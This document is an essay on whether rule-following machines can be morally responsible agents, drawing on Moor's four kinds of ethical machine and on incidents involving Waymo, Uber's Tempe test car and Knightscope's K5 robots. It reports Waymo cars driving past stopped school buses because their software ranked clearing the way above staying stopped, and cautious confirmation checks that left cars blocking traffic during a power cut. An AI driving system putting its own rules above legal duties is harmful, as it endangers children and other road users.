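# Can Rule-Following Robots Be Responsible Agents? Google's Self-Driving Cars, Uber's Vehicles and Knightscope's Security Robots

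## What it means to call a robot a responsible agent

In late September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless taxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Newsday (2025) reported that the officers could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation, so they told the company about the turn instead.

A responsible agent is one that others can rightly praise, blame or ask to answer for what it does. Companies now hire out robots that carry passengers across cities and patrol car parks. A person doing either job answers for how it goes. The robots work within limits that their makers set, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine that does this can be a responsible agent. Some think that keeping to good limits is all anyone could ask of a responsible agent. Others doubt that something that merely stays within limits can be blamed at all.

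"Robot" and "agent" are easier to define than "responsible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* defines robots as physical machines that move, which includes self-driving cars as well as the few robots that look like people. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, distinguishes what an agent does from what merely happens to a thing. An agent interacts with its surroundings and has some degree of intelligence and autonomy. Autonomy here means only that the system acts in a given situation without a person operating it, even though people programmed it. According to Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines*, a robot that can follow only a single pre-programmed route is not autonomous, while a vehicle that can drive many routes and react to what it meets is. The San Bruno taxi was an agent by this standard, but so is a spider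 walking across a table, Misselhorn's example of action at its simplest, and nobody holds a spider responsible for what it does.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Something is causally responsible for an event if it brought the event about, as black ice does a skid or a worn brake pad a collision. This kind of responsibility implies no blame. The taxi was causally responsible for its U-turn, and the San Bruno officers treated it much as a mechanic treats a worn brake pad. They called the turn a "glitch" and hoped that reprogramming would prevent another.

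Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position, and it exists before anything goes wrong. A school-bus driver, for example, is responsible for the children on board even when the trip is uneventful. With a driverless car, it is harder to tell who has taken over the driver's role. In CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, California state senator Dave Cortese asked where "the nearest human" is when a car has no driver. His answer was the remote operator, who monitors vehicles from a distance. He thought this operator should know California's traffic laws as a driver would.

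Legal responsibility is liability to a penalty or an order, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when a car's owner has to pay a parking fine that a friend incurred. Since July 2026, California's police have been able to send a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. In the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026), a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the manufacturer was chosen because it is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". This reason concerns who must fix the problem and leaves open whether anybody deserves blame.

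Moral responsibility is the sense of responsibility that involves blame. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading his messages causes an injury and incurs a fine, but the cyclist can also resent him and demand to know what he was thinking. Philosophers call being open to that demand answerability. Few people make that demand of machines. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that research on "explainable AI" does not aim at systems that explain their own reasoning, since that would take "far more serious moral autonomy than we currently attribute to AI systems". Programs that produce fluent explanations have since become common, but producing a sentence about an action is not obviously the same as answering for it.

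When a person drives, causal, legal and moral responsibility usually fall on the driver, so in everyday speech we use one word for all three. With a driverless car, they fall on different parties. The dispute is about moral responsibility, since nobody doubts that a car can cause a crash or that a legislature can decide where a fine falls.

### When is someone morally responsible?

Philosophers usually hold that a responsible agent must have control, knowledge and the ability to respond to reasons. The first two conditions go back to Aristotle, who excused people for what they did under force or out of ignorance.

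Responsibility depends partly on control. If a driver has her first seizure and crosses into the other lane, decent people do not blame her, because she did not control the car. They would blame her if her doctor had told her not to drive, because she did control the decision to get in. Knowledge matters in a similar way. Someone who reverses over a bicycle that a child has just laid behind the car did not know it was there, but that is a weak excuse if he never looked in the mirror.

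Reasons-responsiveness is the ability to recognise reasons for and against an action and to act differently when those reasons change. One can test for it by varying the case, for example by asking whether a driver would have braked if a child had run into the road. A man driving in his sleep would not have. A person can also have the ability and fail to use it. A driver who speeds past a school but slows down when he sees a police car shows that he can adjust his driving to a reason. People blame him because the children were a better reason to slow down.

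The taxi does fairly well on control, at least in Misselhorn's modest sense of autonomy. It also brakes for children, so its behaviour changes when the facts change. It is harder to say whether a child in the road is a *reason* for the taxi to brake or just an input that triggers the brakes. On the standard account, which Misselhorn sets out and which goes back to David Hume, a reason for acting combines a belief with a "pro-attitude", such as a desire for something to happen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a relaxed test for whether a system has beliefs and desires. Under his "intentional stance", we may treat it as having them whenever that helps us predict its behaviour well. A chess program then counts as wanting to win, and the taxi counts as believing that there is a child ahead and wanting not to hit her. Philosophers who think that a belief has to be a real inner state will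 not accept this. Formosa and Ryan report a similar unsettled dispute over whether moral responsibility needs consciousness and free will.

The intentional stance helps a good deal in predicting what a self-driving taxi will do next, but it seems to help much less in deciding whether to blame it. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor illustrates the stance with a word processor that "believes" its user should spell a word differently. This description works, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to resent the word processor.

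The practical worry is a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems no person can fairly be blamed because a machine chose the action. This could happen if the taxi fails the conditions for responsibility and its engineers fail them too, because they did not foresee the turn and could not have stopped it.

### Rules, judgement, restraint and commitment

Rule-governed ethics is the view that right conduct means following principles that can be stated in advance, such as "keep your promises" and "do not take what belongs to someone else". On this view, a person who borrows a friend's car keys and promises to return them on demand knows what she has to do when he asks for them.

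Suppose a woman is holding her friend's car keys, and he asks for them after six pints of beer. Nearly everyone thinks she should keep them. A defender of rules can add an exception for drunk friends, but would then need others for a friend who is sober but furious and on his way to find his brother, and for one who is drunk but whose daughter has stopped breathing. Rule-free ethics, which philosophers call moral particularism, is the view that acting rightly requires judging each case, not following a set of principles. Particularists think the list of exceptions would never end and that a sensible person doesn't need one.

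Computers run on code, but they don't have to make moral decisions by following moral rules. Formosa and Ryan describe machines into which programmers write a moral theory directly, but also neural networks that learn from many examples of what people judge right and wrong, with no moral principle written down anywhere. Even if no algorithm tells anyone exactly what to do in every situation, people manage to act well, and Moor asks why a robot could not use whatever procedure they use.

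Programmed restraint is a limit on a machine's behaviour that its makers built in and that it cannot override. Simple examples are a child lock on a car door and a governor that keeps a hired van below 62 miles an hour. A careful driver may also stay below 62 for a whole journey, but she could have gone faster. Whether that difference matters morally is one of the main points in dispute, since the van is, if anything, more reliable than she is.

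Being committed to an outcome means treating it as one's own concern, and so changing one's means, rules or plans when they fail to bring it about. Suppose two people each agree to get an elderly neighbour home from hospital, and both book a taxi for three o'clock. One thinks no more about it. The other rings at half past three to check whether the taxi came, learns that it did not, and borrows a car. Both acted reasonably at the start, but only the second was committed to getting the neighbour home. A satellite navigation system is a puzzling case because it changes its route when a road closes, but will still guide a driver to a hospital that shut last year.

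### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

In the same 2009 article, Moor sorted machines by their degree of ethical agency, and much of the later literature uses his scheme. His first category is ethical impact agents, machines whose actions do good or harm, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner arrive at appointments on time. So do the robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar, because they reduce the demand for child jockeys. Formosa and Ryan add the example of a kettle that burns someone's hand, though they say it hardly makes sense to call a kettle an "agent".

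Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, typically about safety or security, built into their design. For example, a cash machine checks that the money is there and pays out the right amount, and an aircraft's warning system alerts the pilot when the ground is near. Moor speaks of "designed reflexes" and even of a built-in virtue. Misselhorn is more sceptical, arguing that the moral qualities of such a device come entirely from its designers, so it does not really possess agency. I think this is right as far as responsibility is concerned.

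Explicit ethical agents identify ethically relevant information, work out what they should do, and act on the result. Moor compares them to chess programs, which represent the board and the legal moves and then calculate a good move. His examples of explicit ethical agents come from fiction, chiefly Isaac Asimov's robots with their three laws. Formosa and Ryan imagine a more realistic case, in which a car that cannot avoid a crash counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, because its program treats maximising happiness as the right thing to do. They think engineers could probably build a very simple version today, and leave open whether anyone should.

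Moor distinguishes explicit agents, which act *from* ethics, from implicit agents, which act only according to it. Misselhorn traces this distinction to Immanuel Kant, who contrasted acting from duty with merely conforming to it, as a merchant does when he is honest because it suits his interests. A cash machine is honest in an even weaker sense than the merchant, because it has no interests.

Full ethical agents do what explicit agents do and also have consciousness, intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things) and free will. Moor's prime example is a normal adult human. He did not expect robots to become full ethical agents in the foreseeable future, and he recommended that researchers aim for explicit agents.

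A car whose maker has capped its speed at the legal limit is an implicit ethical agent. It is also an impact agent, because a machine can be more than one kind of agent. The cap serves safety, but nothing in the car represents safety or weighs it against anything else. The cap would stay the same even if a passenger were bleeding to death on the back seat. A car would be closer to an explicit ethical agent if it could recognise the bleeding as a reason to go faster, weigh that against the danger to other people and drive accordingly. Formosa and Ryan concede that the border between implicit and explicit agents is not sharp.

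The scheme does not by itself determine which machines are responsible. Moor briefly suggests that robots short of full ethical agency could be held "causally responsible" for what they do, and that people could then repair or reprogram them. Holding a robot causally responsible is much weaker than blaming it, and it is the attitude the San Bruno officers took toward the taxi.

### Three makers and four views

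Google's self-driving car project became Waymo, which made the San Bruno taxi's driving system and is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo operates in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), but California has barred it from freeways since 11 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will last until the company shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Uber, the ride-hailing company, sold its self-driving unit and now carries other firms' robotaxis on its app. Knightscope, a Californian company, supplies security robots that patrol places such as car parks. In November 2026 its executives explained to analysts how they meant to combine the robots with traditional guarding (Bosch, 2026, *Knightscope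 Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges*), and in December the company announced cuts of about $24 million a year in operating cash costs (Knightscope, 2026).

Philosophers have taken four views that bear on whether such machines can be responsible agents. The first is that a machine is a responsible agent if it reliably follows the right moral rules. The second is that a programmed machine only carries out people's decisions, so responsibility stays with those who designed, sold or used it. The third is that moral judgement cannot be written as rules, so a machine that only follows rules lacks it. The fourth is that a responsible agent must be committed to how things turn out, whatever rules it follows.

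## How Google's cars, Uber's cars and Knightscope's robots decide what to do

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a car without a human at the controls. Most systems repeat four steps many times a second. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects, such as a lorry ahead and a cyclist to the right. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path that avoids those places. A final check can reject the path if it breaks a limit. A security robot on patrol does something similar at walking pace.

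Engineers can write any of these steps as explicit rules or train a model to learn them from recorded examples. People who say that a robot "just follows its programming" usually mean explicit rules. That description is reasonable for the Uber car of 2018 but poor for a Waymo car of 2026, although the Waymo car still uses some explicit rules, one of which turned out to be important.

### How a Waymo car chooses a path

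A Waymo car has cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the reflections of laser light. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Lidar captures the shape of things with millimetre precision, cameras read street signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed through rain, fog and dust. The car also carries a detailed map of the streets, which Waymo treats as one more input, so that the onboard computer can focus on whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign.

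Two learned models then process the sensor data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast one, which merges the camera, lidar and radar data into objects and their properties, and a slower one, which handles unusual scenes. The slower one is a vision-language model, which learned from pictures and text together. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and then tuned it on driving data. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire, but the lane next to it may be physically clear. A system that only measured free space would drive through, whereas the vision-language model can recognise the burning vehicle as a reason to turn round or take another street. This model is too slow to steer the car, so it supplies hints to the faster part of the system.

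A further component, the "World Decoder", takes the output of both models, predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes one model built to make such predictions, MotionLM (2023), which treats movement as a language. Small motions are the words, a vehicle's path is a sentence, and two cars meeting at a junction are having a conversation. MotionLM is built much like a large language model and continues the conversation in a way that its training data make likely. It can therefore forecast that a van will wait without an engineer having written a rule that vans wait.

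In Waymo's cars, a separate onboard layer checks every path the learned models propose against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path would break a limit or risk a collision, this layer acts as what the company calls a "hard backstop". It is the nearest thing in the car to a programmed restraint, but it isn't simply a list of prohibitions. Waymo describes the layer itself as "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning, which trains software through rewards and penalties.

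The driving model also learns this way. It practises in a simulator where the surrounding traffic reacts to its moves, and it receives rewards and penalties for what it does. Waymo (2026), introducing a new version of the simulator, says the model has practised over billions of virtual miles. Another model, the Critic, searches records of real journeys for poor driving, from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking. Waymo generates better alternatives to the driving the Critic finds, retrains the driving model on them, tests the result and releases it to the fleet once it passes the company's safety process. The cars therefore improve when Waymo releases new software, rather than by resolving to do better after a mistake.

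By Waymo's account, learned models have replaced most hand-written rules in perception, prediction and proposing paths. Developers used to build one module to find pedestrians, another to track cars and another to notice a green light. Waymo now prefers a few large models and lets "the data, rather than brittle human priors" determine what is relevant. It still rejects the purest form of this approach, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering, because nobody could inspect the network's decisions. Its models have to output explicit objects and road layouts along the way so that the checking layer can check them. Neither of Waymo's posts gives a proportion of rules to learning, and both advertise the company's engineering. The claim of a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers also comes from Waymo, but it is relevant context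 for the failures, which happened over more than 200 million miles of driving.

### The bus in Mountain View

In February 2016, before Google's self-driving car project became Waymo, one of its test cars collided with a public bus in Mountain View, California, an accident that was widely reported. The car had moved to the right-hand side of a wide lane to prepare for a right turn, but sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. It stopped and let some traffic pass, then began to edge back towards the centre of the lane at about 2 mph and hit the side of the bus, which was passing at about 15 mph. Nobody was hurt.

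The car had detected the bus. Google explained that the software had predicted the bus would yield because the car was ahead of it in the lane. The test driver, watching the bus in the mirror, had expected the same. The bus driver presumably expected the car to stay where it was. Google pointed out that human drivers misread one another like this all the time.

Google said that "we clearly bear some responsibility", since there would have been no collision if the car had not moved. That reason supports only causal responsibility. But "we" refers to the company, which then did what a responsible party does. It ran thousands of variations of the event in simulation and changed the software so that its cars would expect buses and other large vehicles to give way less often.

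### San Francisco without traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers were without electricity at one point, and described videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

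Waymo's cars follow a rule that treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the system may also ask a remote staff member to confirm that it has understood the situation, a check Waymo introduced in its early days "out of an abundance of caution". When only a few signals are dark, the check causes only a short wait. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer added to the jam. The city was asking residents to stay at home, and Waymo suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

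The check was a cautious rule, and each car, taken alone, was behaving sensibly. A human driver unsure at a dark junction might also wait, but after ten minutes most people would see the queue behind them and either cross carefully or get out of the way. Stanford CIS noted in a commentary on the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them could mean moving particular cars first, which is hard to arrange if the system and its remote staff treat each car separately.

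Waymo's remedy was to send the cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also said it was adjusting the confirmation checks to suit the size of its fleet. It did not call the checks a mistake, and they had apparently worked during smaller outages.

### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to remain stopped. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. This was the first known case of a fault that Waymo later explained to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

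NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why Waymo's cars could pass a stopped school bus while children were getting on or off. The cars had features to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. Then a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the system, in the report's words, "reasoned that it should proceed".

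This didn't require a bad rule. Getting out of the way of a bus is normally right, and the new prediction method was presumably better in most respects. Together they produced a result that neither would have produced alone, which makes it hard to approve a robot's conduct by reading its rules one at a time.

Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October 2025, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers identified the fault the same month, while looking into a rise in such events. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and declared a formal recall in December. The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo knew of 12 police citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

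Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by late January and that, according to a district spokesman, they had continued after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that, according to the district, Waymo had refused.

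Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, that no collision had occurred in these cases, and that the company was confident of doing better than human drivers. He added that human drivers had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year in the district. The comparison is relevant but loose, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so we can't tell from the raw numbers which kind of driver is more likely to pass a given bus. The district's complaint was also less about the rate than about a specific danger to specific children, and it wanted the company to stop until that danger was gone.

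A driverless car can commit a violation even after it stops and requests advice from a human, as happened in Austin in January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, describes the case in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was loading pupils on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights on and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and three cars passed the bus while it stood there. The system sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. A staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and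 the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, as did a car behind it.

Six vehicles broke the law there in a minute or so. Only one of them had stopped to check, and a person gave it the wrong answer. The system was right to stop and ask, but it either could not rely on its own evidence over a person's mistaken answer or did not do so on this occasion. A new employee who could see the red lights flashing would probably ask again if her supervisor told her it wasn't a school bus.

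It is not yet known whether Waymo's November fix failed or the later cases have separate causes. NHTSA began a formal query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 to find out, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator said most of the incidents occurred after the date Waymo reported the fix complete.

Two other recalls in 2026 concern conditions that the cars did not handle. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) covers up to 3,791 vehicles of two generations. According to another NHTSA notice, the software may let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on an update to detect such zones and keep the cars out.

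The system can also do well where its reputation is worst. On 23 January 2026, a girl ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Blad reported that, according to Waymo's own model of the event, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison covers only what happened after the girl appeared. NHTSA also wants to know how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time. Other children and a crossing guard were in the area, and some drivers would have slowed down before anyone ran out.

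### Uber's car in Tempe

Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, was a modified Volvo with a lidar unit on its roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. It could drive itself only on routes that Uber had mapped in advance, at no more than 45 mph. A safety operator sat behind the wheel and had to take over in an emergency. On the night of 18 March 2018 the car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, some way from the nearest crosswalk.

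The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct how the driving system classified the pedestrian. The first detection came from radar and the later ones from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None in the car's way |
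| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
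| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system had a label for pedestrians but never applied it to her. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, since the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

The labels mattered because the software used them to predict where objects were going. It gave anything labelled as a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the system might still have projected her path across the road from her speed if it had kept labelling her as a pedestrian.

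Whenever an object's label changed, the software also stopped using the record of where the object had been. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software treated her as a new object each time it relabelled her. A person who could not tell whether the shape ahead was a cyclist or a shopping trolley would still have seen it moving from left to right.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software placed the pedestrian in the car's path and then, as designed, waited one second before responding. Uber called this "action suppression". It applied to emergencies, defined as situations where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the pause, the system checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator could take control. No sound alerted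 the operator that the pause had begun. Uber had introduced the pause out of concern that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, which would endanger the people in the car and the traffic behind it.

After the one-second delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the crash. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe. In Tempe, the car could no longer avoid the woman within those limits, so the system sounded the alert about 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

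Besides the pause, the software's limits on how quickly and how hard the car could brake also mattered. At the permitted rate of build-up, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum force that Uber allowed, but only 1.2 seconds were left. The Tempe police calculated that the car could have braked at an average of 0.92 times the force of gravity on that stretch of road, while the software permitted 0.71.

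The Volvo had its own factory-installed emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off whenever it was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the results probably somewhat overstate how well the braking would have worked.

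All of this left the woman's safety to the operator, who was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up one second before and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

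But the board also found that Uber had relied on its operators' attention and done little to maintain it. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching it, an effect the NTSB calls automation complacency. A few months earlier, Uber had replaced teams of two with a single operator. It filmed its operators but seldom looked at the recordings. Its training included practice with dummies that crossed the road like jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones. Yet its software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.

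Uber later removed the one-second pause, raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, kept the Volvo's own braking switched on and made crossing the road a possible goal for pedestrians anywhere. It also stopped the software from discarding an object's earlier positions. In the company's simulation, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The NTSB's account barely covers machine learning. Classifiers like the one that failed to recognise the woman are normally trained on labelled examples, but the goals, the pause and the braking limits were design choices that people had made and could change one by one.

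### Knightscope's patrol robots

Knightscope's K5 is a white, rounded robot about five feet tall that weighs around 400 pounds and patrols at roughly walking pace. It has no arms and carries no weapon. The company presents it in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a machine that detects and reports. It has cameras covering every direction, a thermal camera, lidar, sonar, microphones and software that reads number plates.

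The K5 has little freedom. Staff define the area that it may patrol, and the robot moves around inside it, avoids obstacles and returns to its charger without anyone steering it. The client also decides what counts as suspicious. A person in a car park at three in the afternoon is a customer, but the client can ask for an alert if the robot detects someone there at three in the morning. The client can also ask for one if the robot reads a number plate on a list of unwelcome vehicles. Trained software recognises the person or plate, and a rule then determines the response, which is usually to send an alert with pictures to a screen where a human guard can look at it. People can also speak through the robot or have it play recorded messages.

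A human guard notices, judges and acts. The K5 does the noticing, and the person watching the screen, if there is one, does most of the judging and acting.

In July 2016 a K5 robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. His parents said that the robot knocked him down, kept going and ran over his foot. He had a scrape and some swelling. Knightscope apologised and called it a "freakish accident", but said that the robot had veered to avoid the child, that he had run backwards into it, and that it had stopped before he fell. The company added that the robot's sensors had registered no vibration. This is weak evidence either way, because a small foot may produce too little vibration for a 400-pound machine to detect, which would itself be a fault.

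In 2019, police in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, put a K5 with police markings and an emergency button in a public park. When a fight broke out, a woman named Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pressed the button several times. She told NBC News that the robot told her to step out of the way. It then continued on its route, playing a tune and stopping now and then to remind visitors to keep the park clean. Another bystander phoned the emergency number, and an ambulance took away a woman with a head injury.

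The button did not connect to the police. The chief of police, Cosme Lozano, explained that the robot was still on trial and that its calls went to Knightscope. So the robot had done what people had set it up to do. But people could reasonably expect an emergency button on a robot painted like a police car to bring the police, and Guebara lost time because she expected that. If a human guard had walked off humming, she would have blamed the guard. It is hard to see what blaming the K5 would add to blaming the people who installed the button before anyone had connected it.

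Knightscope has since placed robots with clients including car parks, hospitals, casinos and housing complexes. In 2023, the New York police began trying out a K5 in the Times Square subway station. Officers accompanied it on patrol, partly to introduce it to the public. The police stopped using it after a few months.

### Rules kept, missing and broken

Some of these machines failed by following a rule. In San Francisco, the Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation, as their designers intended, and traffic backed up. In Huntington Park, the K5 stayed on its route. The Uber car kept to its one-second pause and braking limits until the crash. Each rule had a sensible purpose, and a machine that broke these rules at random would have been worse.

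In other cases, nobody had supplied the rule that the situation required. Uber's software assigned no explicit goal to people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Google's car in 2016 did not yet allow enough for buses' reluctance to give way, though this was also a bad prediction and so only partly a missing rule. Waymo's recall for construction zones also belongs here, since the planned remedy is to make the cars detect something they had been driving into.

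The school bus incidents are the clearest case of a broken rule, because the law required the cars to remain stopped and they drove on. Under the fault that Waymo described, they broke the law by following their own instruction not to obstruct priority vehicles. In the January case, the car broke the law after following the advice of the person whose job was to help it comply. Whether the Palo Alto robot broke a rule depends on whose account is correct. If the parents are right, the robot failed to stop for a child in its path. On Knightscope's version, it did what it was supposed to do and the child was still hurt.

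The Tempe crash falls under several headings. The software had no rule about jaywalkers but did have a rule about not braking, and the operator broke the company's rule against using a phone. The woman might well have lived if any one of these three things had been different.

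## The view that keeping moral rules is enough

A driving instructor can tell a pupil to give cyclists room and not to hold up traffic, and trust her to decide what to do when she can't do both. An engineer who wants a car to follow the same two rules has to decide beforehand how to measure a breach of each and which takes priority. Researchers have tried this for many kinds of machine. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 48 systems that researchers had built, or described in enough detail to be built, with ethical behaviour as the main aim. Some apply a moral theory directly and others learn from data.

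People who think that keeping moral rules makes a machine a responsible agent are right only if engineers can write the rules in a form a machine can keep, and if being responsible requires nothing more than keeping them.

### Rules with scores and ranks

One of the clearest attempts to write such rules comes from nuTonomy, a self-driving car company that belonged to the parts maker Aptiv. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a "rulebook", a set of rules in order of priority. Each rule gives every possible outcome a score. Zero means the rule is kept, and a higher number means a worse breach. An outcome is the whole course of events on the road, including what everyone else does.

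A score can guide a car that is already breaking a rule, which a plain prohibition can't. If a speed rule records only whether the car ever went above 45 km/h, a car that has done so can't improve its score by slowing down. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time above the limit, so that the car gets back below it as soon as it can. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy that reaches human bodies. A car that can't avoid hitting someone will then slow down as much as possible before the impact. Uber's car in Tempe had no such rule and slowed down only gradually.

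The ranking settles conflicts between rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better. Let r(x) be the score of outcome x on rule r, where lower scores are better. Then x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

Suppose a car comes up behind a lorry that has stopped to unload on a two-way street with a solid centre line. The lorry driver needs five minutes. The car can wait, squeeze past inside its own lane, leaving a gap of 40 centimetres, or cross the centre line and leave a metre. Its rulebook has four rules, scored below by the speed of any impact, how many centimetres the gap falls short of a metre, how far the car goes over the line, and how much time it loses.

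| What the car does | Collision (mph) | Clearance (cm short) | Lane-keeping (cm over) | Progress (seconds lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Squeezes past | 0 | 60 | 0 | 5 |
| Crosses the line | 0 | 0 | 60 | 5 |

Suppose the developers rank the rules in the order of the columns, with collision at the top. Crossing does worse than waiting on lane-keeping, by 60 to 0. To make up for that, it would have to do better on collision or clearance, but both options score zero on those rules. So crossing is not at least as good as waiting. Waiting does worse than crossing only on progress, by 300 to 5, and makes up for that by doing better on lane-keeping, which ranks above progress. Waiting also beats squeezing past because it does better on clearance, so the car waits.

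It would also wait if the lorry had broken down and was going to be there until the evening. Changing 300 seconds to 30,000 makes no difference, because a higher rule always takes priority, however much is at stake under a lower one. Mathematicians call this order lexicographic, after the dictionary, where "azure" comes before "baby" because a comes before b, whatever letters follow.

The developers can get the car moving by ranking progress above lane-keeping. The car then crosses the line rather than waiting, because crossing saves 295 seconds and progress now outranks lane-keeping. It also crosses rather than squeezing past, because clearance ranks above progress. If crossing would make the car hit an oncoming van at 20 mph, crossing scores 20 on collision and the car waits. But with this ranking the car would also cross a solid line to save one second. A better rulebook splits progress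 into two rules. One near the top counts only delay beyond a limit that someone has to choose, say a minute, and one at the bottom counts every second. Censi and colleagues similarly rank a rule against being stuck behind an obstacle above lane-keeping and a preference for short paths below it.

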